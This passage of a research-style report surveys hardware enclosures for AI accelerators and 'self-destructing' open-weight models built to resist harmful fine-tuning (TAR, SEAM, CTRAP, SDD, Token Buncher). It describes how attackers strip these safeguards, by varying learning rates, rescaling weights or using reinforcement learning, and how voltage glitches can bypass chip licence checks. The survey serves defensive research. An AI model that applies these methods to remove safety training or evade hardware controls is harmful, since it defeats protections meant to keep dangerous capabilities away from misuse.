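In 2025, two groups of researchers examined what such an enclosure might look like. Petrie and Aarne wrote their paper for ARIA, a British government agency that funds speculative research. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, by O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, drew on an August 2024 workshop. Its co-authors include Vincent Immler, who helped design the capacitive PUF cover.

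Both groups want to protect weights, but they mainly want accelerators that can prove how their owners have used them, for example to show that a company or country is keeping to an agreed limit on training. Petrie and Aarne call their version a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. A "guarantee processor" monitors what the accelerator does, and a secure enclosure stops the owner from interfering with it.

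The two purposes call for different tamper responses. If the enclosure protects secrets, it should delete all data and keys when it detects an intrusion. Petrie and Aarne add that each accelerator should regularly send an "all OK" signal, so that someone investigates when the signals stop and nobody puts a compromised accelerator back to work. If the enclosure enforces a limit on training, deletion isn't enough, because the owner may not care about the keys and may just want a powerful chip without the guarantee processor. The response has to ruin the chip permanently before the owner can remove its restrictions.

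They describe three ways to permanently disable an AI chip. The first uses large capacitors, charged while the chip is running, which could discharge into critical parts of the chip and burn them out. Manufacturers could add this to existing designs because it needs only fairly simple extra circuits. A more thorough method uses antifuses, tiny links that start out disconnected and that a high voltage permanently connects. A chip could contain thousands or millions of them and work only with a particular pattern of connected and disconnected links. In an attack, the chip would connect large numbers of them and could never work again. Manufacturers can't add antifuses to a finished chip, so they would have to include them in the design. The third and most experimental method puts nanothermite on the chip's surface, where a small electrical pulse would ignite it, as in a smaller version of the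 thermite charges in military devices.

Destroying the processor would not by itself erase the weights in the memory beside it. The weights would fade once the memory lost power or stopped refreshing, but a device meant to protect both the processor and the memory would be safer with a separate circuit to erase the weights.

A PUF enclosure, whose key disappears when someone damages the package, could work without a battery. Petrie and Aarne see a problem with using one to disable a chip. If the key decrypts the firmware that the accelerator needs to run, one leaked copy of that firmware, perhaps from an employee of the manufacturer, would revive every disabled accelerator of that type, because they all use the same firmware. Weights have a similar weakness. A popular model runs on many accelerators at once, and a thief needs to defeat the protection on only enough of them to collect one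 complete copy.

Sealed security modules are established products. Petrie and Aarne counted four devices on sale in April 2025 with the highest FIPS 140 rating, from IBM and a company called Private Machines. Radio sensing and capacitive covers exist as prototypes. A tamper-responsive enclosure for a modern accelerator was still a proposal, and O'Gara and colleagues list robust protection against physical tampering as an open challenge.

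Petrie and Aarne's own plan starts with an easier goal, an enclosure that shows evidence of tampering but doesn't respond to it. They thought the whole plan would cost between $10 million and $100 million. They estimated that adapting existing seals, locks and cameras would take two to ten person-years and that a usable design could be ready in one to three years. They gave lower priority to protection that stops an attacker, partly because they expected companies to develop it anyway to protect their weights.

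Building the protection into the accelerator would take longer. Petrie and Aarne estimated that changing all the leading designs would take one to four years, and that it would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years before the older chips were no longer useful for the most advanced models. If manufacturers had started in April 2025, the change would have been complete in early 2029 at the earliest. Petrie and Aarne hoped for deployment by 2027, so they also looked at parts that a data centre could add to accelerators it already owned.

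They think national governments could probably break the best current enclosures, though no one has publicly done so. It is unclear how much it would cost a government to defeat each additional device once it had learned how.

### Heat, repairs and false alarms

The 4758's tightly sealed package limited how fast its components could run, even though they produced far less heat than a B200. An enclosure that trapped the B200's 1,200 watts of heat would quickly make the accelerator unusable.

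The enclosure could sit between the chip and its cooling plate, but it would have to be very thin and conduct heat very well. Otherwise it has to contain the cooling plate and let the heat out some other way. Air cooling requires holes in the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne suggest covering them with metal-coated foam that lets air through but blocks any straight path for a tool, and using a radio sensor to check that the foam hasn't changed shape. Liquid cooling may be easier to seal. The liquid inside could circulate in a closed loop and pass its heat to a second loop at the wall, so no pipe would lead from the outside directly to the chip.

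Repairs also require opening the enclosure. If it surrounds a single accelerator, the data centre can discard a failed accelerator instead of repairing it. An enclosure around a whole rack is quicker to design because it doesn't have to fit each type of accelerator closely. But the more accelerators it contains, the more often technicians will have to open it, and their legitimate access creates the same weakness that banks faced with their service engineers. A thief who gets through the enclosure also reaches every accelerator inside.

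Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare accelerators so that a sealed rack can tolerate a few failures. This is simpler in a rack like Nvidia's NVL72, where every accelerator connects to a central switch. Google's accelerators connect to their neighbours in a grid, so if one fails, the others have to route data around it.

How much harm a false alarm does depends on the response it triggers. If each accelerator in a cluster of 100,000 had a false alarm once in eight years on average, which would be tolerable for a single device, the cluster would have about 12,500 a year, or 34 a day. If each alarm only erased the keys and weights, the developer could reload them from encrypted storage. A bank may have to fetch parts of a master key from several safes, but a developer's key server can supply keys automatically. Someone would still have to check that nobody had tampered with the accelerator,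 and a wipe during a training run could interrupt thousands of other machines.

If every alarm burned out the chip, the cluster would lose an eighth of its accelerators each year. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would normally accept an extra cost of 1% to 2%, or about 5% if regulations required it. To keep losses to 1% a year, each accelerator would have to average a century between false alarms. A sensible design could therefore erase the weights at the first sign of trouble but destroy the chip only when several independent sensors agreed. Waiting for them to agree would give an attacker more time to disable the destructive circuit, but the weights would already be erased.

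### What lawmakers and Nvidia have proposed

US lawmakers have focused on where AI chips are rather than on what happens when someone opens them. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, aims to stop people from smuggling advanced AI chips to China. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the bill would let companies track chips through inspections, their own statements, or signals from the chips. None of these methods requires a chip to erase or disable itself.

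*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March 2026. That version would require the government, within a year of the bill becoming law, to mandate a security mechanism on every covered chip that companies export, using techniques "feasible and appropriate" when the law takes effect. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections, because a smuggler could prepare for a predictable visit. This is a good objection, and it also applies to any enclosure that only records tampering.

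By November 2026, the bill was one of three chip measures that Congress might include in its annual defence bill, according to Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026). Rehman expected the final text in December.

Tracking a chip by signal would still depend on protecting a key inside it. One method is to send the chip a random number and time its signed reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away. But if smugglers extracted the chip's signing key, they could leave a cheap computer at the approved address to reply in its place.

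The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said Nvidia staff had told him that tracking was feasible, though never in writing. Nvidia didn't respond to questions about his account. The company already has a tool called Fleet Intelligence, announced in December 2025. It lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible* (2026).

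Nvidia's chief executive told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that the tool helps to detect and prevent smuggling, but that no company could stop smuggling alone. His written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), doesn't mention disabling chips remotely.

O'Gara and colleagues suggest that reliable location reports could allow someone to deactivate chips that turn up in a prohibited country. They also discuss offline licensing, in which a chip works only while it holds a valid licence. An expiring licence is harder to defeat than a remote "off" command, because an owner can block the command by disconnecting the chip from the network, but a disconnected chip still stops working when its licence expires. Petrie and Aarne point out that a three-month licence would let an owner ignore new rules for up to three months, while shorter licences would be more trouble for honest users.

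The chip has to enforce the licence itself while in the hands of an owner who may want to get around it. Petrie and Aarne warn that a well-timed voltage disturbance can make an unprotected chip accept unauthorised firmware, which could leave out the licence check. A licensing scheme would therefore need much the same sensors and enclosures as one that protects the weights.

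## What are self-destructing models, and how well do they resist retraining?

Hardware can protect a model's weights only while they stay inside it. Once a developer publishes them, any remaining protection has to be in the weights themselves. Self-destructing models are meant to stay useful for ordinary work, but harmful fine-tuning should either fail or ruin them.

The name "self-destructing model" is slightly misleading, because the attacker's own training does the damage, and only to the copy being trained. The downloaded file stays unchanged. Unlike a secure coprocessor, the model has no alarm and no stored secret to erase.

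### Making a harmful task as hard as starting over

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues first presented the idea of self-destructing models in a November 2022 preprint. Their 2023 version, *Self-Destructing Models*, came out after the weights of Meta's Llama model had leaked online despite restricted access. In it, they argued that developers should expect weights to become public eventually and should make them as harmless as possible beforehand. Their goal, which they called task blocking, was to make fine-tuning the released model for a harmful task take so many resources that an attacker would prefer to start from scratch.

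To measure this, they compared two attackers who have the same *n* examples of the harmful task and can search equally hard for a good training method. One starts from the released model and the other from a model with random weights:

advantage(*n*) = best score from the released model − best score from random weights

If the result is zero or less, the released model gives the attacker no help. The researchers defined a similar measure for computing costs but left testing it to later work.

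Their method used meta-learning, which trains a model according to how it will respond to further training. It repeats three steps:

1. A simulated attacker fine-tunes a copy of the model for the harmful task.
2. The program measures how well the copy now performs that task.
3. It adjusts the original weights so that the next simulated attack will go worse, while keeping the model good at a permitted task.

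In a task with only two possible answers, a model that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because the attacker can reverse its answers. The researchers therefore let the simulated attacker correct for reversed answers.

The researchers tested the method on BERT-tiny, a very small language model, using short professional biographies. The model was supposed to recognise each person's profession but resist learning to identify their gender. The researchers first replaced all pronouns with "they" or "their", because otherwise even an untrained model could identify gender with over 90% accuracy after ten examples.

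In the final test, the attacker could try 50 combinations of training settings, but the protected model learned to identify gender hardly better than a model with random weights did. It could still recognise professions. The protection method simulated 16 steps of an attacker's training, which was enough even though the attacker could train for up to 1,000. An older method that removed information from the weights without simulating later training appeared to have no effect.

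The experiment blocked one task, chosen in advance, in a tiny model. The researchers also trained the model directly on the professions task, so the result doesn't show that a protected model would remain useful for other work. "Self-destructing" here meant only that the model was a poor starting point for learning the blocked task.

### TAR and the limits of simulated attacks

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) applied meta-learning to large language models in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They reported that attackers could not remove the safeguards added by their method, TAR, even with hundreds of fine-tuning steps.

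Qi and colleagues later repeated the attacks on TAR and another defence with small changes. A different random seed, training program or set of examples was enough to overturn the original conclusions, according to the summary in *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026).

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SDD*, also tested TAR on the chat version of Llama 2. After fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, the share of answers with the worst harm rating rose from 3.3% to 56.7% with TAR, and to 50% for the unprotected model. Chen and colleagues were presenting a rival method and may not have set up TAR as well as its inventors would have, but their result agrees with Qi's.

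A defence trained on simulated attacks may work only against similar ones. The attacker acts second and can choose a different method.

### SEAM's three-part loss

In *Self-Destructive Language Models*, Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025) presented SEAM, a method meant to make harmful training damage the model. Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights to lower its loss, a number that measures how badly the model fits a set of examples. The gradient of the loss shows how quickly the loss rises as each weight increases, so each step of fine-tuning moves the weights a small distance against the gradient.

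SEAM uses two sets of examples, one of harmful requests with harmful answers and one of ordinary requests with helpful answers. It trains the model to minimise

*L* = *L*<sub>ul</sub> + *αL*<sub>up</sub> + *βL*<sub>sd</sub>

where *α* and *β* set the relative weight of the parts.

- ***L*<sub>ul</sub>, unlearning:** This falls as the model fits the harmful answers worse, so an attacker needs more training steps to restore them. More steps also do more damage.
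- ***L*<sub>up</sub>, utility preservation:** This falls as the model gets better at refusing harmful requests. Wang and colleagues found that it also kept the model stable while the first part was pushing harmful answers away.
- ***L*<sub>sd</sub>, self-destruction:** This is the cosine of the angle between the gradients of the harmful and ordinary losses. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Minimising it pushes them in opposite directions.

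Suppose a model has only two weights, and the gradient of its harmful loss is (3, 4). An attacker moves the weights against it by a hundredth of its length, which changes them by (−0.03, −0.04). The harmful loss falls by about 0.03 × 3 + 0.04 × 4 = 0.25. The effect on the ordinary loss depends on that loss's own gradient:

| Gradient of ordinary loss | Cosine | Change in harmful loss | Change in ordinary loss |
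|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | 0.96 | −0.25 | −0.24 |
| (4, −3) | 0 | −0.25 | 0 |
| (−4, −3) | −0.96 | −0.25 | +0.24 |

In the first row, learning the harmful task also improves the model's ordinary work. In the last row, which shows the situation SEAM tries to create, every gain on the harmful task reduces the model's general ability by nearly as much.

This calculation holds only for a small step, because both gradients change as the weights move. It also assumes that the attacker follows the harmful gradient alone. Unless the two gradients are exactly opposite, some directions still reduce both losses, though more slowly. Only experiments can show whether the trap lasts through a long attack or one designed to preserve the model's general ability.

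Minimising the third part exactly would require second derivatives, which describe how the gradient changes. For a model with 7 billion weights, they would fill a table with about 5 × 10<sup>19</sup> entries. Wang and colleagues instead estimate the effect by shifting the weights slightly and measuring how the gradients change.

### SEAM under weak and strong attacks

Wang and colleagues mainly tested SEAM on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. They trained the protection with 4,000 harmful examples from BeaverTails, a public dataset covering 14 kinds of harm, and 4,000 ordinary examples. They then fine-tuned the model on 1,000 other harmful examples in five attacks of increasing strength.

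They measured harmfulness with a program that rates answers from 0 to 100, and general ability by averaging the scores on four standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. The figures after each attack are averages of 20 runs.

| Attack | Harmfulness, unprotected | Harmfulness, SEAM | General ability, unprotected | General ability, SEAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 5.0 | 51.6 | 50.8 |
| 1 (weakest) | 47.3 | 2.6 | 51.7 | 47.9 |
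| 2 | 77.5 | 3.1 | 50.6 | 42.7 |
| 3 | 80.4 | 5.5 | 49.7 | 39.3 |
| 4 | 78.8 | 0.2 | 49.8 | 25.8 |
| 5 (strongest) | 79.5 | 0.0 | 50.2 | 26.6 |

The unprotected model became very harmful and lost almost none of its ability. The protected model kept refusing harmful requests under the weaker attacks. Under the two strongest attacks, its performance fell to roughly the level of guessing, and its answers became strings of words such as "to", "the" and "you".

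The self-destruction term caused the collapse. When the team left it out, attacks had little effect on the model's general ability. Leaving out the utility term ruined the model before anyone attacked it.

Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if it scores above 10 for harmfulness and still scores above 30 for general ability. No attack in their main series on Llama 2 produced a compromised model, but three of their other runs did. A protected Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters scored 17.5 for harmfulness and 40.4 for ability, and one with 8 billion scored 12.6 and 35.5. Without protection, both models scored about 78 for harmfulness under the same attacks, so SEAM still greatly reduced harmfulness.

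In the third case, the team trained SEAM on seven of the 14 harm categories and attacked it with examples from the other seven. The weakest attack raised harmfulness to 11.7 and left general ability almost intact at 49.7. Stronger attacks reduced harmfulness to near zero and damaged the model, so the trap carried over to new categories, but not reliably under light training.

### Attacks designed around the trap

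The researchers also tried attacks tailored to SEAM's design. They mixed harmful examples with ordinary ones, added a term to preserve general ability, put random noise in the gradients, tried to reverse the self-destruction term, and left the middle layers unchanged. None of these compromised the model by their definition. Gentler training over many more steps eventually destroyed the model without making it very harmful.

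However, several runs ended just below the limit. When one in five examples was harmful, harmfulness reached 9.5 and general ability stayed at 50.8. The paper describes a loss of ability that grows with the share of harmful data, but its figures show almost no loss, so in this test the model resisted the harmful examples without destroying itself. When the attacker added a term to preserve ability, harmfulness reached 9.4. A slightly lower limit would count both runs as successful attacks, although the unprotected model's harmfulness reached about 77 and 66 in the same tests.

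A collapsed model was hard to repair. The team retrained one on 10,000 examples, either ordinary, harmful or a mix of the two, using about 50 times as much computation as the original attack. Its general ability score rose from 24.5 to at most 25.8, compared with 51.6 for the original unprotected model. However, an attacker who has kept a spare copy would have little need to repair the collapsed one.

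One known attack that needs no retraining succeeded 98% of the time against SEAM, compared with 99% without protection. Further training on more varied refusals reduced the success rate to 36%. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, likewise found that people could get harmful answers from models protected by SEAM or TAR without any fine-tuning, because the models still contained the underlying knowledge.

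### CTRAP: training the model to say "error"

*CTRAP* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) combines a simulated attack with deliberate collapse. During safety training, the method calculates where one step of harmful fine-tuning would move the weights. It then adjusts the original weights so that the model would answer everything with the word "error" after that step. In one example after an attack, the protected model began a normal sentence and then repeated "error" over and over.

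SEAM controls the angle between two gradients, whereas CTRAP specifies what a damaged model should produce. CTRAP also looks only one step ahead, so the size of that step matters. Its protection weakened when the step was too small or too large.

After fine-tuning on 500 harmful examples, an ordinary version of Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 gave harmful answers 65.5% of the time, compared with 11.3% for a version with CTRAP. Across three models and a range of attacks, the average rate of harmful answers was 4% with CTRAP and 25.1% without it. Accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning was about the same with and without CTRAP, but safety training took 2.8 times as long with it.

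These tests assumed a fine-tuning service, where customers upload examples and the provider trains the model. The provider controls the settings and can limit how long training lasts. Someone who has downloaded the weights faces neither restriction, so the results are weaker evidence for open-weight models.

### SDD: good answers to the wrong question

Chen and colleagues' method, Self-Degraded Defense (SDD), uses ordinary fine-tuning, with no simulated attack or control over gradients. The training data consists of about 8,000 pairs, each combining a harmful request with a good answer to something else. For example, a request for help with violence might be paired with instructions for making coffee. A program checks that the answer is unrelated to the request, so that a question about bombs isn't paired with useful chemistry.

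An attacker who trains the model to give harmful answers also makes its previous answers less likely. With SDD, those previous answers are clear and well written, so suppressing them should damage the model's ability to write good answers in general.

To support this, Chen and colleagues prove that harmful training can reduce general ability under some conditions, but they don't prove that SDD creates those conditions. The evidence for the method is therefore mainly experimental.

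After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, the ordinary Llama 2 chat model gave answers with the worst harm rating 80% of the time, while the version protected with SDD gave none. SDD did less well on the version of Llama 2 without chat training, where the share of such answers was 43.3% without SDD and 18.1% with it. Harmful fine-tuning also cut the protected chat model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, from 47 to 29. The paper's main comparison of general ability has no score for an unprotected model after the same training, so it doesn't show how much of the loss was due to SDD.

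The released model also answers harmful requests with irrelevant text instead of refusing. Chen and colleagues made a version that first states its refusal, and it resisted harmful fine-tuning about as well as the released one.

### Token Buncher: leaving reinforcement learning nothing to reward

SEAM, CTRAP and SDD all assume that the attacker trains the model to copy harmful answers. An attacker can instead use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers, a separate program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Token Buncher*, found that reinforcement learning made models more harmful than copying did and damaged their other abilities less.

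Reinforcement learning needs variety in a model's responses. If the model always gives the same refusal, every attempt gets the same score, so there is no better response to reinforce. Entropy measures this variety, and Feng and colleagues proved that the size of the training gradient can't exceed a constant times the square root of the entropy. They therefore trained their model to respond to harmful requests with as little entropy as possible.

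Because the limit on the gradient scales with the square root of the entropy, a moderate reduction in entropy doesn't lower the limit much. A model that chooses evenly between two answers has an entropy of about 0.69. If it chooses one of them 99% of the time, its entropy falls to 0.056, about a twelfth as much, but the limit is only about 3.5 times lower.

Token Buncher's second component makes the model less useful if an attacker gets past this limit. It adds small random variations to the probabilities of words the model would almost never choose. The variations have little effect in normal use, but an attack that moves probability away from the refusal amplifies them, and the output becomes nonsense.

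Feng and colleagues tested several defences against four kinds of reinforcement learning. The table gives their results for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The arithmetic test consists of school word problems.

| Protection | Arithmetic score before the attack | Harmful answers after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4% | 70% to 80% |
| CTRAP | 60.2% | 56% to 77% |
| SEAM | 36.4% | 62% to 72% |
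| Token Buncher | 87.6% | 0% to 1.3% |

The models protected by SEAM and CTRAP also kept some of their abilities after being attacked. On a test of specialist knowledge with malicious questions, the attacked SEAM model got 51% to 53% right, compared with 63% to 65% for the attacked unprotected model.

The large loss of arithmetic ability before any attack conflicts with Wang and colleagues' finding that SEAM barely affects ordinary use. The two teams used different tests and mostly different models. Wang and colleagues also searched for good settings for each model, while Feng and colleagues used each rival method's default settings. SEAM may work better than it does in this table, but a developer would need to tune it carefully and check more than multiple-choice scores.

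Token Buncher's protection depends on training examples that cover the kinds of request an attacker will use. When the attack used role-play and invented scenarios that the training had not covered, about 14% of answers were harmful. Adding some examples of these requests to the protective training reduced that to below 1%, but a developer can't anticipate every variation.

An attacker could also first train the model to copy harmful answers, then switch to reinforcement learning. In the team's tests, this made the model more harmful but damaged its general ability, and adding SEAM's self-destruction term increased the damage. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that such combined defenses aren't perfect and that attackers may develop better methods.

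### What happened when others kept training

The inventors of a defence choose which attacks to test, but a real attacker can try several and keep the best result. *TamperBench* (2026), a benchmark, therefore applies a range of attacks to 21 open-weight models and records the highest harmfulness that any of them achieves and the average for malicious attacks. It also checks whether the models remain useful.

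Zloczower and colleagues asked what would happen if an attacker used an ordinary method for longer. They reviewed 15 defences and divided them into two groups. "Anchoring" defences, such as TAR, are meant to stop a model from learning harmful behaviour. Self-destruction defences, including SEAM, CTRAP and SDD, are meant to make that learning ruin the model's general ability. All 15 are designed for a limited kind of attack, such as a small change to the weights or a short simulated training run, but an attacker need not stay within those limits.

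The team tested six of the defences, including CTRAP and SDD, on four models at three attack strengths. In all 72 runs, the model ended up more harmful than when the developer would have released it, by an average of 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1. On Llama 3.1, under the strongest attack, all six protected models ended within 0.013 of the unprotected model's harmfulness.

A self-destruction defence is meant to leave the attacker with a model that is no longer capable, so it can work even if harmfulness rises. In several runs, harmfulness rose only as general ability fell. One anchoring defence kept harmfulness low throughout on one model. In most runs, though, the defences only delayed the attack.

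The six did not include SEAM, and in Wang and colleagues' own tests, longer training destroyed the model. It is still unknown whether prolonged fine-tuning would also do so in an independent test.

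## Do the lessons of hardware erasure apply to a model the attacker already holds?

A secure coprocessor can destroy a key for good only under certain conditions. Most of the successful attacks on erasing hardware worked by removing one of them:

- **The attacker can reach only one copy of the secret.** The IBM 4758 generated its own private key inside the sealed package and sent out only the matching public key, so there was no second copy to steal. The iPhone 5c lacked this protection, and Skorobogatov could restore its memory from a backup after every few guesses.
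- **The response has its own power.** The 4758's tamper circuit ran on a battery, while smartcards depended on power that the attacker could withhold.
- **The sensors are running before the attacker gets access.** A sensor that is switched off, or that a sudden voltage drop has frozen, can't start the erasure.
- **The secret is small and separate from everything else.** A device can wipe a 32-byte key in less than a millisecond without touching the gigabytes of ciphertext that the key protects.

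Smith and Weingart also required that the secret had been unknown to outsiders from the moment the device created it, and that no software attack had leaked it since.

### An open-weight model meets none of these conditions

Publishing a model gives every attacker a copy, which they can duplicate as often as their storage allows. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and a fast drive can copy that in well under a minute. If harmful fine-tuning ruins the working copy, the attacker can start again from the downloaded file. Training programs can also save the model at intervals, so the attacker may only need to go back to the last version saved before the collapse.

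The developer can't recall the file either. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document from the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, point out that a company can open a closed model later but can't close an open one. After release, the company can no longer restrict access, monitor use or withdraw a faulty version, and a corrected version helps only if users install it.

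A model file has no power supply or sensors. During fine-tuning, the attacker provides the computer, the electricity and the training program. They can pause after every few steps to measure how harmful and how capable the model has become, and nothing alerts the developer.

The harmful capability can't be separated from the rest of the model the way a key can be separated from the data it protects. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), knowledge is hard to remove or substantially change once a model has absorbed it. Encrypting the weights under a short key would give the developer something small to erase, but people who run the model on their own computers need the decrypted weights.

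The attacker therefore never has to race against erasure. As with an intrusion that triggers no sensor, the attacker can take as long as they need.

### How much repetition helps

Suppose an attack on a device has a 20% chance of success and ruins the device when it fails. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − 0.8<sup>*n*</sup>

| Independent attempts | Chance of at least one success |
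|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 5, for example on five devices holding the same key | 67% |
| 20, for example by restarting a downloaded model | 99% |

To keep an attacker's overall chance of succeeding below 10% over twenty attempts, the defender would have to reduce the chance per attempt to about 0.5%. For a thousand attempts, the chance per attempt would have to be about 0.01%.

Real attempts aren't independent, and this sometimes favours the defender. A deterministic defence produces the same result each time the attacker repeats an attack exactly. If the 20% is the chance that an attack works on a particular model at all, twenty identical attempts together still have only a 20% chance of succeeding.

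SEAM behaved similarly. When Wang and colleagues repeated their main attacks with different random seeds, the results hardly varied. Even in the attack that left the protected model most harmful, its average harmfulness score was nearly four standard deviations below their threshold for counting it as compromised, so an attacker would gain little by rerunning the same attack.

An attacker who changes something after each failure is more likely to succeed. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) retested ten defences at several learning rates, which control how far each training step moves the weights. All ten failed at one or more of these rates.

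Their results for TAR show how much an attacker can learn from one failed attempt. They used WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological threats, on which guessing scores about 25%. At the lowest learning rate, the TAR-protected model's score rose only from 29% to 31% in 510 steps. At a rate five times higher, it passed 60% in about 126 steps. An attacker who had seen the first run fail would naturally have tried a higher rate next.

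If an attacker's chance of success starts at 20% and rises by ten percentage points after each failure, the chance of succeeding within five attempts is 93%, compared with 67% if it stayed at 20% for each attempt. Hardware attackers also learn from their failures where the sensors are, but they lose much more with each failure.

### A spoiled device and a spoiled training run

An attacker who spoils a device usually loses the secret they wanted. They can practise on modules bought elsewhere, but those don't contain the bank's keys, so they get only one real attempt unless several devices share the secret.

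An attacker who spoils a training run loses only computer time. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested models with 6.9 billion parameters against unusually long attacks of 10,000 training steps. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one such run costs about $50, at $5 an hour for an Nvidia H200 processor. At that price, twenty complete failures would cost $1,000.

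That estimate assumes that the 17 hours O'Brien and colleagues reported, on two processors, covered all four of their runs. If each run took 17 hours, one would cost $170 and twenty would cost $3,400. An attacker could also spend less by abandoning hopeless runs early.

Larger models are more expensive to attack. If the cost grows in proportion to the number of parameters, the $50 run would cost about $5,000 on a model a hundred times larger, and the attacker would need a cluster of processors and the skill to use it. Tse and colleagues therefore expect the risk from the largest open-weight models to come mainly from well-resourced attackers. But an attacker who succeeds can publish the altered model, and then nobody else has to repeat the work.

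### The defenders' best case

Self-destructing models don't have to be unbreakable to be useful, since Henderson and colleagues wanted them only to raise the attacker's costs. Hardware has never been unbreakable either, and one of Visa's criteria for payment terminals was that an attack should cost more than $25,000. A defence that raised the cost of a training run from $50 to $25,000 would make the attack 500 times more expensive.

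A saved copy defeats a defence that relies on collapse as a punishment, because the attacker can restore the model and try again. It would not defeat a defence in which every way of training the model to be harmful ended in collapse, because the restored copy would collapse too.

SEAM tries to make a model's general ability depend on weights that harmful training has to change. Such a model would be more like a PUF enclosure, where damaging the enclosure destroys the key, than a device that wipes its memory. If that worked completely, it wouldn't matter that a model file has no sensors to detect an attack or power to erase itself.

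The comparison with hardware is limited because an attacker can copy a model's weights exactly, test the effect of a change and then reverse it. Nobody can duplicate a PUF cover, so an attacker who carelessly makes a hole in it destroys the only cover that yields the key.

An attacker also has many more ways to change a model than to get through an enclosure. Anyone trying to reach the electronics has to pass through the enclosure somewhere. A model with 7 billion weights can change in 7 billion independent directions, while SEAM's self-destruction term controls the angle between two gradients. The attacker can vary the training examples, the training method and the layers trained, or add new layers. Wang and colleagues tested several such variations. They left for future work any attacks that pursue one harmful task while preserving the model's other abilities.

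Rosati and colleagues showed how an attacker can get around a defence by rearranging the weights. Their own method, SpecDef, multiplies parts of some weight matrices by a large number and adds layers that cancel the effect. The model's answers stay almost the same, but fine-tuning becomes unstable.

A toy model with two weights, *a* and *b*, shows why. It multiplies its input by *a* × *b*. Suppose an attacker wants to raise the output for an input of 1 from 1 to 1.1, and takes one step of ordinary gradient descent on half the squared error, with a learning rate of 0.01.

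| Starting weights | Output before the step | Output after the step |
|---|---|---|
| *a* = 1, *b* = 1 | 1 | 1.002 |
| *a* = 10,000, *b* = 0.0001 | 1 | About 100,000 |

Both versions initially give the same answer. In the second, the large weight magnifies any change to the small one, so a normal training step overshoots by far. In a real model, a learning rate low enough to prevent this would leave most of the weights almost unchanged. With a multiplier of 10,000, every attempt to retrain an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in hazardous biology broke down, at every learning rate the team tried.

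An attacker who understands the trick can multiply the two weights back together. They can also spread the large number over several layers. For example, 10,000 can be split into four weights of 10, which disturb training far less. Rosati and colleagues prove that this approach can undo a broad class of defences that work by slowing training, and that the computation it needs grows only in proportion to the size of the model. When they tried it on one protected layer of the Llama model, the biology score recovered within a few training steps once they had added enough layers.

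The retest of ten defences did not include SEAM. SEAM also aims to make the model collapse rather than to slow its training, so the proof doesn't settle whether an attacker can avoid that collapse. Still, someone who downloads a model has all its information from the start, whereas drilling through a PUF cover destroys information the attacker never had.

### Open weights, a provider's service and sealed hardware

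Whether a race exists depends on who controls the original weights.

| | Open weights | Fine-tuning through a provider | Weights sealed in hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds usable weights | Anyone who downloads them | The provider | Whoever hosts the sealed accelerators, but only inside the enclosure |
| Starting again after a failure | Unlimited | Only while the provider accepts new jobs | Requires another device that holds the weights |
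| What could detect an attack | Nothing | Checks on the training examples, the tuned model and its use | Sensors in the enclosure |
| Is there a race? | No | Yes, between the provider's checks and the customer's misuse | Yes, between the erasure and the theft |

An attacker can remove a model's safeguards even when the provider keeps the weights. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier attack that did this to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's own fine-tuning service, with ten harmful examples and for less than 20 cents. An attack that cheap leaves little time for monitoring once the tuned model is in use. But the provider controls when the customer gets access, so it can finish testing the tuned model first.

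The provider can also limit the number of attempts, as a phone's passcode counter does. If each attempt had a 20% chance of success and the provider closed the account after three failures, the attacker would still succeed about half the time, and could then try another account. So the limit works well only when the defence rarely fails.

Self-destruction is more useful in a service where the provider controls the training than in an open-weight model, because attackers have many fewer ways around it. Henderson and colleagues point out that running and monitoring such a service takes considerable resources, and that malicious users can switch to an equally capable open-weight model if one exists.

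With sealed hardware, the attacker must again physically reach the weights before the hardware erases them, although tamper-responsive enclosures for modern accelerators are still only proposals. A saved copy helps the defender here, because only the developer can use it to restore wiped weights.

### Never teaching the capability

A device can't reveal a key it has never held. For a language model, the equivalent is to leave dangerous knowledge out of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns from an enormous collection of text.

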